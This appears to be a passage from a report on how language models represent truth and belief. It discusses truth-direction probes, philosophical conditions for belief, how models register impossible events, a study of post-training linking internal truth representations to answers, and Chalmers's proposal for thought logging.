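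Probes trained on both kinds of sentence do much better. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single truth direction to statements about cities and Spanish words, with and without "not", in the language model Qwen3-32B, then applied it unchanged to other true and false statements in 15 models. A randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one between 94% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. But with a threshold strict enough to let through only 1% of the false statements, the probe typically recognised half of the true ones.

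*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) explains mathematically, for a very simple model, why a network trained to predict text, including false text, would develop such a direction. Suppose a text makes one factual statement and then begins another. If the first was true, the second probably will be too, so the model should put more of its probability on the correct ending. If the first was false, the model should spread its probability over more endings. A network that registers whether the text has been true so far can therefore predict better. A truth direction appeared even when the training text contained no falsehoods.

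### When an internal state counts as a belief

A state that separates true from false statements may not be a belief. We can test people's beliefs by offering bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model can't collect the dollar, and it's unclear whether the model would want it. But researchers can inspect and change everything inside a language model, so the two philosophers propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

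- *Accuracy.* The state should be right about most matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Part of the reason to speak of beliefs is that true ones would explain why the model does so well.
- *Coherence.* It should give matching verdicts on "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite ones on a statement and its negation. It should also work for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
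- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. A direction that means "true" for geography and "false" for arithmetic would fail.
- *Use.* The model should draw on the distinction between true and false when it decides what to write.

No single condition is enough. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to check online or being what most Westerners believe. They can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer can't accept both that it is even and that it is odd. However, what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, and so is what is true in some imaginary world.

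These conditions fit well with the requirements this report set for a meaning representation. Accuracy and coherence concern whether the state's value follows the truth, and use is the strongest of the three senses of "evaluable". Current truth directions do well on accuracy and on coherence under negation, and they partly carry over to new subjects. They are weakest on use, because most of the evidence comes from probes.

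A computer probably doesn't need a belief about every sentence to understand language, since people understand plenty of statements they have no opinion about, including the one about the stars. It is more reasonable to require beliefs only in easy cases, as with working out truth values.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

Truth conditions also cover situations that never come about. Someone who understands "She cleaned a cloud" doesn't just doubt it, but sees that it couldn't happen. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied whether language models register such differences. They distinguish four kinds of event:

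- *probable*: chilling a drink using ice
- *improbable*: chilling a drink using snow
- *impossible*: chilling a drink using fire
- *inconceivable*: chilling a drink using yesterday

The sentences come from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which found that people give the last two kinds about the same near-zero probability but can still tell them apart. So the difference between fire and yesterday isn't just how likely the event is.

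Lepori and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ only in their category, recorded a model's activations at each full stop, and subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's. They averaged these differences to get a direction, for example from "impossible" to "probable". To sort a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction.

In models with at least two billion weights, this worked at least as well as comparing the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences, and sometimes much better. Comparing probabilities tends to pick the wrong sentence when the impossible one contains closely associated words. The models systematically gave "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "traveler", although only the traveler could fund research. The directions mostly got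 such pairs right, and also worked for kinds of impossibility and nonsense that hadn't been used to make them.

The researchers then used these directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. The table shows some results for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model.

| Someone is about to ... | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
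|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The sleepless nights are the most interesting part. A dictionary of semantic markers could rule out chilling a drink with yesterday, because yesterday isn't a physical object. But it couldn't distinguish five days without sleep from five years, because that difference depends on what human bodies can do.

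It is less certain whether the models use these directions. In a preliminary test, the team pushed the activations of two small models along them. Gemma-2-2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon". A push towards the impossible produced "new song", and a push towards the inconceivable produced "smile". Other results made less sense. For example, a push towards the impossible produced a laser as a tool for measuring furniture, although lasers can do that.

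### When the answer is wrong but the information is there

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) compared what probes could read from language models with what the models answered. The study covered six fairly small models, each in a *base* version, trained only to predict text, and a *post-trained* version, trained further to act as an assistant.

In one test, the models had to say whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were true or false. Laubrock compared the probabilities they gave to the two answers and summarised the results as a sensitivity score. A score of 0 means "True" is equally likely for true and false statements, and a negative score means it is more likely for false ones. The highest possible score here was 4.54.

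| Model | Probe on base version | Answers of base version | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all four base versions, but OLMo 2's answers barely reflected the difference, and Apertus's tended to be wrong. A habit of answering "False" can't explain this, since it would affect true and false statements alike. When Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements without "not" in these two models, it labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. The base versions' answers may therefore have had the same flaw as the early truth probes, depending on whether the city and country matched, regardless of the "not". Laubrock didn't check this for individual sentences.

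Post-training repaired the answers. To find where in the model the change occurred, Laubrock copied activations from a post-trained version into the base version. At the sixteenth layer, copying only the activations for the few tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, was enough. The score of the Apertus base version rose from −0.87 to 4.15. This suggests that much of the change was in how the model reads out information it already had. That doesn't explain all of the repair, because in OLMo 2 the activations for the statement itself accounted for up to 82% of it at an earlier layer.

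A model's wrong answer doesn't prove that it lacks the information. The tests of grammar in GPT-3 also suggested this.

But if only a probe can find the verdict, the model isn't using it. The base version of Apertus had a state that met Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of accuracy for these statements but failed their condition of use, at least on this task. Laubrock also tried pushing the activations along the direction that separates true from false negated statements. In the post-trained versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, this moved the answers as expected, and by more than pushes in other directions did. In the base versions it had no clear effect. Laubrock treats this as a consistency check, not independent proof, but it fits the idea that post-training connected the verdict to the answer.

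"Represented" can also be too strong a word. In the other main part of the study, the models had to say whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Here too, the probes did well but the models answered badly, and post-training made their answers worse on average. However, a simple classifier that counted words did at least as well as the probes. The activations contained the clues because the texts did, so the probes' success doesn't show that the models had drawn any conclusion from them.

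### What a log of a machine's thoughts would need

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that going beyond single experiments of this kind requires more than finding a system's concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The Golden Gate Bridge feature has the same limitation. We need to know which *propositions* the system represents, meaning things that can be true or false, such as that the bridge is large.

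We also need to know the system's *attitude* to each proposition. It might believe that a war has broken out, want that to be true, suppose it for the sake of argument, or give it a probability of one in four. These states have the same content but lead to different behaviour.

Chalmers's long-term goal is *thought logging*, a running record of all of an AI system's most relevant attitudes. Researchers would have to read the attitudes active at a given moment from the system's activations. They would have to read the inactive ones from its weights. These are like your belief that Paris is the capital of France, which you hold even when you are asleep.

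Existing methods fall well short of that. Li and colleagues' probe comes close to reading propositions, but it covers only one attitude, roughly "true according to this text". A truth direction is meant to capture another, "true in the actual world". The two should differ for a story in which Paris is in China, and a log would have to record them separately. Chalmers notes that there has been little work on attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

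Chalmers suggests using more modest terms than "believe" and "want" for machines, because some people will object that a machine has no mind and so can't do either. We can say that a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of getting it to 70, without crediting the thermostat with a mind.

He traces the project back to David Lewis, the critic of semantic markers. In 1974, Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how one could work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. The philosopher Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem but allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. Like Lewis, researchers who study language models have every physical fact available but no agreed way to get from those facts to beliefs, desires and meanings.

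### Who does the evaluating?

A probe can test only for statements that researchers think to look for. In TextWorld, the game's software supplied the list of statements, and Tang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 100 objects. The model might divide up the world differently. It may have no single state for "the chest is empty", but several states from which a probe can work it out. This is a serious problem for thought logging, which has to find the propositions as well as their values. It matters less for the beaker result, because changing the activations made the model treat a second beaker as empty, whatever its own categories are.

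Here too, the probe might be inferring the answer itself. A complex enough probe could detect "You pick up the key" in the activations and compute from it that the chest is empty. Li and colleagues therefore used a linear probe, which they considered too simple for such inference. They also tested it on a network with random weights, which passes on information about the words but has learned nothing about chests. The probe got 11.3% of whole situations in TextWorld right with the random network and 53.8% with T5, and only the difference can be attributed to what T5 had learned.

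Even that difference may overstate the case, since training could put the words into a form that is easier to probe. The experiment with the two empty beakers is better evidence than all the percentages in the first table, because the model had to produce the new behaviour without any probe. Its set of texts is smaller and more artificial, however.

### Falling dominoes

Gupta and Pruthi argue that even if a model tracked every situation perfectly, this would not amount to human-level understanding. They dispute the idea that a system understands the world if it has a *world model*, which they define as an internal record of things, their states and the rules by which these change.

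Their best example comes from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. He imagines a computer made of dominoes that pop back up a moment after they fall. Chains of falling dominoes split, join and run in loops, and together they test whether a number is prime. To test 641, you set up a row of 641 dominoes and push the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a certain stretch of dominoes falls. Because 641 is prime, that stretch stays up.

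In a network of dominoes built to test whether 641 is prime, a particular domino never falls because 641 is prime. A system that tracks every domino can correctly answer that the domino's neighbours never fell, and that theirs didn't either, but this answer leaves out the fact that 641 is prime.

One reply is to let the record include more abstract facts, so that "641 is prime" becomes one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi object that a defender could then answer any failure by adding another state, so nothing could refute the theory. The theory would also be circular, because "world models can capture understanding if we put understanding into the states".

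That is a fair complaint about a theory that makes no predictions in advance, but the claim that a particular network has a state for primality is easy to test. A researcher could look for a state that distinguishes prime from composite numbers, change it, and see whether the network now predicts that different dominoes will fall. Nanda and colleagues used a similar test to confirm the general rule in their small network for clock arithmetic.

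Gupta and Pruthi claim that tracking situations isn't a good account of understanding. They make the same point about mathematics, where someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

All this is about understanding *why* something is so, which is more than understanding a sentence that says it is so. A child who has never heard of prime numbers still knows what would make "That domino didn't fall" true and can look to see whether it is.
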